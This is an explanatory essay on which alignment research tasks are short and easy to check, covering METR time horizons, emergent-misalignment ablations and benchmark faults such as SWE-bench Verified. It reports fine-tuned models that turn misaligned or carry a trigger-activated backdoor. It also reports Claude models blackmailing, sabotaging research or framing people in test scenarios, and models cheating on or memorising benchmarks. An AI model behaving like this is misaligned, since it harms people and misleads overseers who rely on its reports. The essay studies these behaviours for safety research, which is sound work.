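# Which alignment research tasks are short and quick to check

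## How a research task can be sorted by length and by how it is checked

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. Some researchers run ablations, experiments that remove or change one part of a method or dataset to see what that part contributes. Others look inside a model for features, patterns of activity that they try to match to a meaning. Still others red-team models, which means deliberately searching for inputs or situations that make them misbehave. Much of the daily work is ordinary programming. Someone also has to read all the results and decide whether a model is safe enough to release, and no single experiment settles that.

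Alignment research tasks differ in how long they take and in how well anyone can tell whether the result is right. Both differences matter in practice now that researchers have started giving alignment work to AI models. An automated alignment researcher is an AI agent that proposes alignment methods, runs the experiments and revises the methods based on the results. Current models finish short tasks far more often than long ones. A task is checkable if its result can be judged right or wrong by a program, by comparison with a known answer, or by experts who agree. This lets people supervise work that they did not do and perhaps could not follow. Tasks that are both short and checkable are therefore the easiest to give to AI models, though researchers disagree about how much of the remaining work models can also do.

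### Time horizon

A task's time horizon is how long it takes a skilled person, and a model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure for models at METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. The paper put the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, at about 50 minutes.

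METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the organisation updates as it tests new models, sets out the method. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, and times them on most of its tasks. The geometric mean of their successful attempts becomes the task's length. AI agents then try the same tasks, six runs each, and METR fits a logistic curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time. If t is the human time for a task and h is the agent's horizon, the curve can take this form:

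p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance of success is one half, whatever β is. The same curve also gives horizons for other levels of reliability. Taking β = 1 as a round number, an agent with an 8-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on 2-hour tasks, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 5 minutes. METR reports an 80% horizon alongside the 50% one but no 99% horizon, which would take many more tasks, and very short ones, to estimate. Someone who delegates a task and plans to use the output unchecked needs something like the 99% figure, while someone with a quick and dependable check can accept 50% and discard the failures.

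A time horizon measures how hard a task is and doesn't directly measure how long an agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon means a success rate of about 50% across two-hour tasks, but the rate varies from task to task. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The human times come from people who are new to the problem, so someone who already knows the project might need much less time. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since many workers could split them up. Some alignment projects that look enormous are also small tasks repeated many times, such as labelling a very large number of features.

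METR's latest figures are from November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that time horizons on METR's tasks, which are mostly software, now double about every 3.6 months. At that rate they would grow tenfold in a year. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

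The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reported that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 earlier in the year was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. Cotra explained that METR's test suite had few very long tasks and that the human times for those were more often guesses. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis treating the human times as uncertain. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less certain. If the human times were systematically off by as much as one person typically differs from another, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the 27-hour figure anywhere from about 12 to about 62 hours.

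Equal steps in human time are also unequal steps in difficulty for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models to estimate how human time converts into difficulty for AI. Difficulty barely changes between about 2 and 30 minutes and climbs steadily elsewhere, so it rises much less from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although each is a tenfold jump. Knowing whether a research task takes five minutes or twenty is therefore probably little help in predicting whether a model can do it, while knowing whether it takes an hour or a day helps a lot more.

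A larger limitation is that METR's headline time horizons come from tasks that a program can mark. METR chooses self-contained tasks with clear success criteria, and in follow-up work it found that agents do substantially worse under holistic scoring than under algorithmic scoring. The November update included some tasks that call for judgement. Kinniment and colleagues say that models are also improving on hard-to-score work, but from a lower level. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports a test in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another test, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

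The way models are trained is a likely reason. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, is simplest when a program can check the answers. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It cautioned that tasks that are harder to verify may not have seen the same speed-up. A 27-hour horizon is therefore good evidence about 27-hour tasks with an automatic score, but weak evidence about a 27-hour attempt to work out whether a model is honest.

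### Feedback delay

A task's length does not include feedback delay, the time between finishing a piece of work and learning whether it succeeded. A researcher may spend an hour on a training script and then wait a week for the training run. METR's own evaluations have a milder delay. The roughly 1,000 runs that one model requires should take about a day, but the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks because infrastructure breaks, some tasks need repair, and several people review the runs in which a model may have cheated.

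In a 2020 draft report on forecasting advanced AI, Cotra used the similar phrase "horizon length" for something closer to feedback delay. Her term refers to how much data is needed during training to determine whether a change to the model made it better or worse, measured by the time the model spends processing that data.

The longer a result takes, the fewer chances a researcher has to be wrong and recover. Someone who gets an answer every hour can try dozens of variations in a week, most of them bad, and lose very little, but monthly answers allow only twelve tries a year, and each needs much more thought beforehand. Some alignment claims can't be checked until some unknown future date. For example, nobody can observe whether a training method will keep a far more capable future model honest until such a model exists.

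### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

In 2024, Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, placed research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy, and these are the usual terms for how checkable a task is. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) build on that distinction in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute. Crisp tasks have clear success criteria on which experts agree, and the paper's examples are proving a mathematical result and writing the code for an experiment. Fuzzy tasks, such as working out what a research paper implies, lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about them.

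Fuzzy tasks can still be easy to judge. Almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, although nobody could write down the exact rule they use. Bowkis and colleagues therefore single out the hard-to-supervise task, a fuzzy task on which human judgement is systematically wrong, so that approval does not show correctness. A lab could correct for independent random mistakes by adding reviewers and taking the majority view, but this does not help when the reviewers share a blind spot.

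Alignment research runs into hard-to-supervise tasks because researchers usually can't directly measure the property they care about. Nobody can safely put a powerful model in a position to do serious damage to see what it does. Researchers instead measure a proxy for the property, such as a benchmark score for honesty. Calculating the score is a crisp task, but deciding how much it reveals about the model's honesty in real use is hard to supervise, according to Bowkis and colleagues. Work that looks crisp also involves fuzzy decisions, because whoever builds a test has to choose which behaviours to look for and how to interpret what the model did.

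The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), divides research by how it can be evaluated. In "number-go-up" research, evaluators mainly ask whether a clear quantitative measure improved. In normal science, they ask whether a hypothesis fits the data, whether it makes new, testable predictions, and whether the mathematics is correct. People evaluate conceptual research mostly by thinking about it, without experiments or formal proof. Carlsmith's standard examples of conceptual research are philosophy and futurism.

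Leike's and Carlsmith's schemes only partly overlap. A proof is as crisp as a task can be in Leike's terms, but Carlsmith classes mathematics as normal science because it has strong, well-established methods of evaluation, even though no rising number measures progress. Carlsmith also counts interpreting a surprising experiment as normal science, but by Leike's standard that task is often fuzzy. Leike's terms are more useful for asking whether experts will agree on a verdict, and Carlsmith's for asking what kind of evidence they would use to reach it.

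Neither scheme explains what makes one check better than another. The AI researcher Jason Wei offered a list in a 2025 essay, *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, which argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to do it. Wei named five properties:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- The check can handle many solutions at once.
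- Its verdicts track the real quality of a solution closely, with little noise.
- It can rank solutions by how good they are, where a cruder check would only pass or fail them.

A software test for a piece of evaluation code does well on objectivity, speed and scalability, and on noise too if the programmer wrote it carefully, but it often returns only a pass or a fail. An honesty benchmark is fast, runs on thousands of answers and produces a fine-grained score, but people may disagree about whether the answers it rewards are the honest ones. By Wei's list, the benchmark looks like an excellent check for the task "raise this score" but may be a poor one for the task "make the model honest", and the difference lies entirely in how somebody words the task.

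### Length and checkability as separate axes

It would be convenient if the short tasks were also the checkable ones. Many are, but there are clear examples in all four combinations.

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Short | Fixing a bug so that an evaluation script passes its tests | Judging, in one paragraph, that a test is relevant to the behaviour researchers worry about |
| Long | Writing a machine-checked proof | Judging from a whole body of evidence that a new model is safe |

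A proof may take a mathematician months. Once it is written in a formal language, a proof checker, a program that tests every step against the rules of logic, can check it regardless of where the ideas came from. People still have to make sure the theorem's statement expresses what they wanted to know. This can be hard, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof, so the length of the task hardly adds to the supervisor's work.

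The paragraph about relevance, unlike the proof, is quick to write but hard to check. Bowkis and colleagues give an example that involves a "model organism", a model that researchers have deliberately given some bad property. The question is how relevant an experiment on that model is to whether the next AI agent is scheming, that is, covertly pursuing a hidden objective. A researcher could write an answer in ten minutes, but there is no answer key, and a wrong answer could undermine every safety assessment that cites the experiment. A manager who sorted these two jobs by length alone would delegate the paragraph and keep the proof, even though the proof is easier to supervise.

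A task's length and the way it is checked are not fully independent. A longer project usually involves more small judgement calls, and any of them can add a decision with no clear right answer to work that is otherwise easy to check. The categories are also coarse, since "easy to check" can describe a check that takes a second or a month, and one that is right nearly always or just most of the time.

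### Five questions for any research task

Five questions place a task more exactly than the table can.

1. How long does the task take a skilled person? The answer should cover one unit of work, so that a small job repeated ten thousand times still counts as small.

2. How soon does the result arrive? This is the feedback delay, and it includes computing time and any human review that has to happen before anyone can trust the result.

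3. What does the checking? It may be a program, a known answer or a panel of experts. Increasingly it is a judge model, a language model that grades another model's answers. Judge models are fast and cheap enough to grade far more than people could, but their verdicts are themselves predictions, and a judge may share weaknesses with the model it grades.

4. How often does the check err? A check can fail good work or pass bad work, and passing bad work is the more dangerous error when an AI agent can try again and again. Suppose a check wrongly passes 5% of bad results and its errors are independent. An agent that submits 20 bad results will get at least one of them through about 64% of the time (1 − 0.95^20). An error rate that is tolerable for a person who submits one result a month may be far too high for an agent that submits hundreds overnight.

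5. Does passing the check mean that the work achieved its real aim? Part of the answer can come from a held-out test, which uses data kept from whoever develops a method to see whether its gains carry over. A method that only fits the quirks of its development data will do badly there. A held-out test does not close the gap between a proxy and its target, however. If the development questions and the held-out questions both measure honesty badly in the same way, a method can score well on both and leave the model no more honest than before.

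## Running ablations to find what causes a behaviour

Researchers run an ablation when a model does something and they want to know which part of its training is responsible. The procedure hardly changes from one case to the next, which is a large part of why ablations are quick:

1. Fix a baseline, meaning a starting model, a dataset, a training method and a set of test questions.
2. Change one thing and keep everything else the same.
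3. Train each version several times with different random seeds. The seed sets the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples, and runs that differ only in their seed can produce models that behave differently.
4. Put the same questions to every trained model and score the answers in the same way.
5. Compare the scores, and work out whether chance alone could have produced the difference.

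Most of these steps are routine once somebody has written the code. Step 2 needs the most thought, because what looks like one change is often several.

### The insecure-code experiment

In February 2025, Jan Betley, of the nonprofit Truthful AI, and colleagues reported an effect they named emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on 6,000 requests for simple code, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security hole. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also began to praise Nazis and recommend enslaving humans when asked about topics unrelated to programming.

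Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while GPT-4o without the extra training almost never did. The choice of questions explains much of the gap. According to Schreiber and Goldstein's *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), the team registered the 48 questions behind the lower figure in advance, but picked the eight behind the 20% figure afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour.

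The insecure-code dataset is unusual in several ways: it is narrow, it is all code, the code is unsafe, and the user doesn't know it is. To find out which of these mattered, the team trained more models on altered data. Owain Evans, who directs Truthful AI, described the conditions in a 2025 talk, *Emergent Misalignment*. None of the first three comparison models in the table scored noticeably above zero on the eight questions.

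| Condition | What the team changed | What happened | What this ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure code | Same requests, safe code in reply | Almost no misaligned answers | Any narrow training on code has this effect |
| Educational | Same insecure code, but the user asks for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a class | Almost no misaligned answers | Insecure code has this effect whatever the reason for writing it |
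| Jailbroken | Training to accept harmful requests | Almost no misaligned answers to innocent questions | The insecure-code model has merely lost its refusals (it still refuses most harmful requests) |
| Evil numbers | Number sequences containing 666, 911 and the like | Misaligned answers when questions resemble the training format | The effect needs code |
| Backdoor | Insecure code only when a trigger appears in the prompt | Misaligned answers only with the trigger | The effect always shows up on ordinary prompts |
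| Base model | A starting model with no training on human preferences | Misaligned answers, more often than in chat models tested the same way | The effect depends on preference training |

The educational condition is the most informative because its replies are the same insecure code, so only the users' requests can explain the difference. Betley's team took this to mean that the model learns from what a reply implies about its writer. A reply suggests malice if it gives a beginner insecure code without telling them, but not if a teacher asked for that code.

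The educational condition rules out less than it first seemed to. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, retrained GPT-4.1 on the educational data with seven seeds. The models still behaved almost perfectly on the plain questions, but when the same questions came with a note about preparing class materials, 7.1% of answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero either way, and GPT-4o barely showed the effect, at 0.3%. So for GPT-4.1, at least, the legitimate purpose had made some of the misbehaviour depend on a cue that the original eight questions did not contain. The condition doesn't always reduce misalignment in smaller models either. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, repeated it on a model with 14 billion parameters and got 1.8 to 5.2% misaligned answers from the insecure-code versions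 and 4.5 to 8.0% from the educational ones, so the educational versions were, if anything, more misaligned.

### Smaller and cheaper versions

Later in 2025, Turner and colleagues at Imperial College London replaced the code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice or advice on extreme sports. According to Quanta Magazine, their models gave malicious answers 40% of the time and were more coherent than the original models. A bigger effect is easier to study because it takes fewer answers to detect.

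Turner's published models also use a low-compute training method called LoRA, or low-rank adaptation. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every entry of each weight matrix W, while LoRA keeps W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model uses W + BA instead. The models that Nadaf studied are 5,120 units wide, and a square matrix of that width has about 26 million entries. At rank 32, B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows, so LoRA trains 327,680 entries, or 1.25% of the number in W. At rank 1, it trains only 10,240. Emergent misalignment still appears with a single rank-1 adapter, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) note in their review of the field in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*.

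By a rough estimate, one training run can take only minutes. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token (a word or part of one), so one pass through 6,000 examples averaging 300 tokens each needs about 1.5 × 10^17 operations for a 14-billion-parameter model. A data-centre chip that performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second would finish in a little over six minutes. Loading the model and sampling answers add to that, but the whole comparison should still fit easily into a morning.

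The versions that need little compute reproduce well. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested the medical, financial and sports versions on 168 questions, asking each question eight times, and reports misaligned-answer rates of 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3%.

A method that needs less compute can change the result, though. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on the original insecure code in two ways. With LoRA, which ran on a single small GPU, 3.4% of answers were misaligned. When they updated all the weights, which took eight large GPUs, the rate was 0.3%. Model size matters too. Schreiber and Goldstein tried insecure code on 12 open models, and the only two that became misaligned on both seeds had more than 200 billion parameters. A researcher who picks a small model to save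 time may therefore be studying something slightly different from what happens in a large one.

### How many answers, and how many training runs

Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of its answers, and a researcher thinks that removing part of the training data would bring this down to 15%. The usual target is 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if it is not. The number of answers needed from each model is approximately

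n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% power. With 0.20 and 0.15, this gives 7.84 × 0.2875 / 0.0025, or about 900. Sampling 900 short answers from each model takes minutes. A drop from 20% to 5% would need only about 70, because the required number falls with the square of the difference.

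Published studies often use fewer than 900 answers per condition. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) samples 50 answers to each question, or 400 per condition. That is more than enough to detect a drop from 20% to 5%, but it would detect a drop from 20% to 15% a little less than half the time. A null result with 400 answers per condition is therefore poor evidence that a change had no effect.

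The formula also assumes that the answers are independent. Answers to the same question resemble each other, so Nadaf treats the question rather than the answer as the unit of evidence. Nine hundred answers to eight questions give a very precise measure of behaviour on those questions but little evidence about behaviour on others. The choice of questions can change the result a lot, as in Betley, where the rate fell by more than two-thirds when the team moved from the selected questions to the registered ones.

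Sampling more answers from a model doesn't show how much results vary between training runs. Schreiber and Goldstein trained each of their 12 models with two seeds and scored alignment from 0 to 10. For Llama-3.1-70B, the gap between the insecure and secure versions was 0.99 points with one seed, which was not statistically significant, and 2.06 points with the other, which was highly significant. Three of the 12 models showed the effect with only one of the two seeds, so a researcher who trained each of those once could have reported either result. The spread was much wider in a related experiment, in which Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on harmless facts that together match Hitler's biography. Under one prompt, the models trained with some seeds never claimed to be Hitler, while others did so up to 90% of the time.

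The number of runs a comparison needs depends on that spread. If the misbehaviour rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, detecting a 5-point difference with 80% power takes about 17 training runs per condition, even with unlimited answers from each. With a standard deviation of 2 points, four runs per condition are enough. Common practice is closer to four. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), for example, repeats its experiments with three seeds and reports the average. For a 14-billion-parameter model, 34 short runs (17 for each of two conditions) take an afternoon on a few GPUs. That many runs are not feasible for a company's largest model, so a single run per condition may be the only evidence available.

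### Noticing the effect and explaining it

The comparisons in the table were quick, but nobody could have planned them before the team found the effect, which happened by accident. According to Quanta Magazine, the team was studying whether models can describe their own behaviour. They asked the insecure-code model to rate the security of its code out of 100, and it answered 15. It then rated its own alignment at 40, which made them wonder whether it really was misaligned. Anna Sztyber-Betley, a computer scientist and Betley's wife, suggested asking for a napalm recipe, but the model refused. The alarming answers appeared only when the team moved on to harmless questions, such as what to do when bored.

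Evans told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, that the team had also run a small survey asking people to predict the result, and that the respondents did not expect it. It is hard to put a time horizon on this kind of work, because a skilled person can run the experiment in a day or so once someone has the question, but there is no sensible estimate of how long it takes to think of the question.

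Finding an explanation has also been slow. In November 2026, Domingues and colleagues sorted the proposed explanations into three groups and concluded that the question was still open. In the first, models pick up many personas from the text they first train on, and fine-tuning strengthens a villainous one. The second group attributes the behaviour to the intent or context that the data implies, and the third to the training process itself.

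Much of the evidence for the persona account comes from ablations inside the network. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) strengthened single features in well-behaved models and produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. Nadaf found a small set of persona-related directions in a model's activity before any fine-tuning, and removed them throughout training. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. But removing the persona-related directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training data, so it may have blocked more than a persona. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that fine-tuning also weakens some features, and that reactivating them can restore good behaviour.

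Other ablations count against the persona explanation. Drake and Eberstadt steered a model away from its persona direction while training it on bad medical advice, and misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 50%, with three seeds. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that misalignment can arise without a change of persona. They measured how close each test question was to the training data inside the original model, and found that the fine-tuned model tended to give worse answers to closer questions (an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and misbehaviour). They also rewrote advice as code and code as advice while keeping the content, and misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. Part of the difference between Turner's rates and Betley's may therefore come from the format of the data rather than how harmful its content is.

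None of these results is obviously wrong, but they come from different models, datasets and training methods, so Domingues and colleagues think nobody can yet test the explanations against each other. Ordinary confounds are also a problem. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes misaligned models that seemed to recover after a few good examples. The quick recovery was largely an artefact of a difference in length between the good and bad training answers, and it disappeared once the researchers evened out the lengths. Finding this out took another ablation, and someone had to suspect length first.

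### When the test score favours the wrong data

Even a clean ablation can lead to a bad decision. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) were trying to stop Anthropic's Claude models from acting unethically to reach a goal. In fictional scenarios that gave the model a goal and an unethical way to reach it, Claude Sonnet 4 blackmailed people, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime in 22% of cases on average.

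The team first tried the obvious remedy, training on thousands of similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well, but this lowered the rate only to 15%. They then trained on responses in which the assistant reasoned openly about ethics, and the rate fell to about 3%. Expanding this dataset from about 30 million to 85 million tokens lowered it to about 1%. Judged by the rate alone, the problem looked nearly solved.

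Separate automated audits, which covered a broader range of misbehaviour, did not show the same improvement. The team had more success with 3 million tokens of data quite unlike the test, made up of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. This dataset matched the larger one's test score with one twenty-eighth of the data and gave the best overall audit result. Released models showed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on test-like scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

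On the test score alone, the two datasets tie, and a slightly larger set of test-like scenarios might well have done better. But after training on the test, a low score is only weak evidence about behaviour elsewhere.

The same score was a much better guide for studying the advice data. The advice conversations didn't resemble the test scenarios, so a lower score was evidence that good behaviour had carried over to a new setting. The team had built the dataset in several steps and left steps out one at a time. The misbehaviour rate was about 1% with the full procedure and 2% without the step in which Claude revised the users' questions, a difference within the margin of error (telling 2% from 1% with 80% power would take about 2,300 answers per condition). Without the final step, in which Claude rewrote the responses to fit Anthropic's written principles for it, the rate was 19%.

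### Ablations and the five sorting questions

With working code and a small model, one comparison probably takes about an hour of a skilled person's attention, which makes ablations well suited to AI agents. Running the comparison with seventeen seeds only repeats the same short task.

Ablations on small models give results within hours. The delay grows with model size and training length, and for a large production run it can cancel out the time saved on everything else.

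Usually a judge model scores the answers and a statistical test compares the totals. Most studies of emergent misalignment copy a scheme from Betley's team, in which the judge rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 on alignment and at least about 50 on coherence, so that gibberish doesn't count. Judges vary in quality. Drake and Eberstadt's judge agreed with GPT-4o on 97.8% of verdicts, and with the researchers on all 100 answers they checked by hand. Li and colleagues' judge, which rated how evil an answer was, had a correlation of only about 0.6 with human ratings.

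**How often the check errs.** The statistical test raises a false alarm 5% of the time by design, and bugs in the experiment's code add errors that no significance test will catch. Scoring choices also change the measured rates. Drake and Eberstadt's rerun of one of Betley's experiments gave 6.6% counting only coherent answers and 4.8% counting all of them. An ablation can tolerate some bias in the judge, because bias that affects both versions equally largely cancels out. When *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* raised its threshold from 50 to 90, the rates changed but the pattern before and after fine-tuning did not. The bias doesn't cancel out when the change being tested also alters something that affects the judge's scores, such as style or length.

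**Whether passing means success.** A well-run ablation settles whether one change moved one score in one model, but most researchers want to know more. Domingues and colleagues scored eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, and found that models with almost the same overall misalignment rate could differ greatly in which kinds they showed. A change that does not move the overall rate may therefore still have replaced one kind of misbehaviour with another.

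## Writing training and evaluation code

An ablation that takes an hour to run depends on existing code. An alignment experiment usually needs four pieces of code. The data preparation code turns raw material into training examples and sets some questions aside for testing. The training script adjusts the model's weights using those examples. The test harness gives the test questions to the trained model and saves its answers, and the scorer turns each answer into a verdict or a number. In the insecure-code experiment, the scorer consists of the judge model and the cut-offs that define a misaligned answer.

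Writing this code is in most respects a short task that is quick to check. If the code crashes, the researcher knows at once and can often fix it within minutes. Silent errors are harder to catch, because the code runs to the end but doesn't compute what the researcher intended. Nobody knows in advance what a new experiment should show, so a wrong number can be mistaken for a finding.

| Piece of code | What confirms it within minutes | What can go wrong silently |
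|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | It runs, unit tests pass, and a few printed examples look right | Test questions, or close copies of them, end up in the training data |
| Training script | The loss falls, and the model can memorise ten examples | The script trains the model on the users' requests as well as the replies, or uses the wrong prompt format |
| Test harness | It reproduces a published score for a public model | It cuts off long answers, or lays out prompts differently from the training script |
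| Scorer | It gives the right verdict on answers with known verdicts | It flags good answers, or counts unreadable ones as good |

A unit test is a small program that runs one function on an input with a known output. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the training text, so it should fall during training.

### Prompt formats and leaked questions

Chat models are trained on a fixed layout, with special markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. If the training script and the evaluation harness use different layouts, nothing crashes, because a model will continue any text it receives, but the model may behave differently. This could have changed a result in the emergent misalignment experiments, where the models trained on "evil" numbers gave misaligned answers when the questions resembled the training format. A harness with another layout might have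 shown no effect. Printing one complete prompt, exactly as the model receives it, takes a minute and catches many of these mistakes if the person reading it knows the correct layout.

Leaked test data makes a model look better than it is. Suppose a model can answer 60% of new questions, but a tenth of the test questions were also in its training data and it has memorised those answers. It will score 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 100% = 64%, and the four-point gain could be mistaken for a real improvement. A program can find exact copies in seconds. Finding paraphrases takes more work, and researchers outside a company usually can't search its models' pretraining data.

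Reproducing a published number is probably the best quick check, because it tests the harness and the scorer together. But a match on one model doesn't guarantee that the scorer will score another model correctly.

### A scorer that flags good answers

Suppose 2% of a model's answers are bad. The scorer catches all of them, but it also wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. It reports

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.069

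or 6.9%, more than three times the true rate, and 71% of the answers it flags are fine. More generally, if p is the true rate of bad answers, s the share of bad answers that the scorer catches and f the share of good answers that it wrongly flags, the reported rate is

r = ps + (1 − p)f

A training method that removed every bad answer would lower the reported rate only from 6.9% to 5%, a drop of a little over a quarter. The distortion is worst when bad answers are rare, which is what developers want. For a model that misbehaves 20% of the time, the same scorer gives a rate of 24%, which is fairly close.

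Two faults can also cancel out. If the scorer missed a fifth of the bad answers as well, it would report exactly 20% for the model that misbehaves 20% of the time. A researcher who tested the scorer by reproducing that published figure would conclude that it worked, then get 6.5% for the model whose true rate is 2%.

A researcher can find false alarms quickly by reading answers the scorer flagged. In the original example, 20 answers chosen at random have a 37% chance of including no false alarm, while for five flagged answers the chance is about 0.2%. Missed bad answers are harder to find because they are scattered among hundreds of good ones, so it is quicker to write some bad answers and see whether the scorer flags them.

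### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of how well AI models write software, is one of the best-documented cases of faulty evaluation code. It has 500 problems, each from a real issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of the issue and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests check that the issue is gone and that nothing else has broken. These tests are fast, objective and easy to repeat, so they do well on most of Wei's list.

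OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, after three engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 problems from an older benchmark and OpenAI had removed the bad ones. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

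In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a specific implementation. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked requirements the description left out. One change to a mathematics library had fixed three issues, and the tests checked all three, but the model received a description of only one.

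OpenAI chose these problems because a strong model had trouble with them, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But even if the other 362 problems were perfect, the 82 faulty ones would make up over 16% of the benchmark. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page on its own runs of the benchmark, gives an earlier estimate of 5 to 10%.

The benchmark had also leaked into training data. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning for one of them, it recalled a parameter from the project's release notes that the tests required but the problem description did not mention.

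Overly strict tests lowered scores and leaked answers raised them, so a score could look plausible even with both problems present. *SWE-bench Verified* by Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, lists a top score of 97% on September 1, 2026. A model with that score fails only 15 of the 500 problems, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI's engineers judged faulty, which coding skill alone is unlikely to explain. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models.

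Scores also depend on the harness. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark as flawed. According to its notes, Epoch instructs models not to change the existing tests, because a model might otherwise sensibly rename a function and then fail the hidden tests. It also deletes the part of each project's history that contains the human solution, and leaves out 16 problems that don't run reliably on its systems. After Epoch upgraded its tools, environments and token limits in February 2026, scores rose significantly for the key models it retested.

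OpenAI's audit had recommended the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. After a second audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken as well and withdrew the recommendation. Some tests were too weak to reject incomplete fixes. AI agents did part of the checking and are making such audits cheaper, although human reviewers identified more broken tasks (34.1% against 27.4%).

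SWE-bench Verified was public and many companies used it, yet its faults still took about 18 months to become fully known. An alignment team's private evaluation may have only a handful of users, so similar faults could easily go unnoticed for longer.

### Code that passes tests and code that is fit to merge

Even good tests show only whether code does what they check. Software project maintainers, who decide which changes to merge, also care whether a change will cause problems later. METR (2026) asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written changes to three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, without telling them who or what had written each one. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. This figure is adjusted for the maintainers' strictness, because they accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that their projects had merged.

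Some of the rejected changes were just untidy, but others didn't fix the issue or broke code elsewhere. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and the models couldn't revise their work after feedback. The study is therefore better evidence about the tests than about what current models can do.

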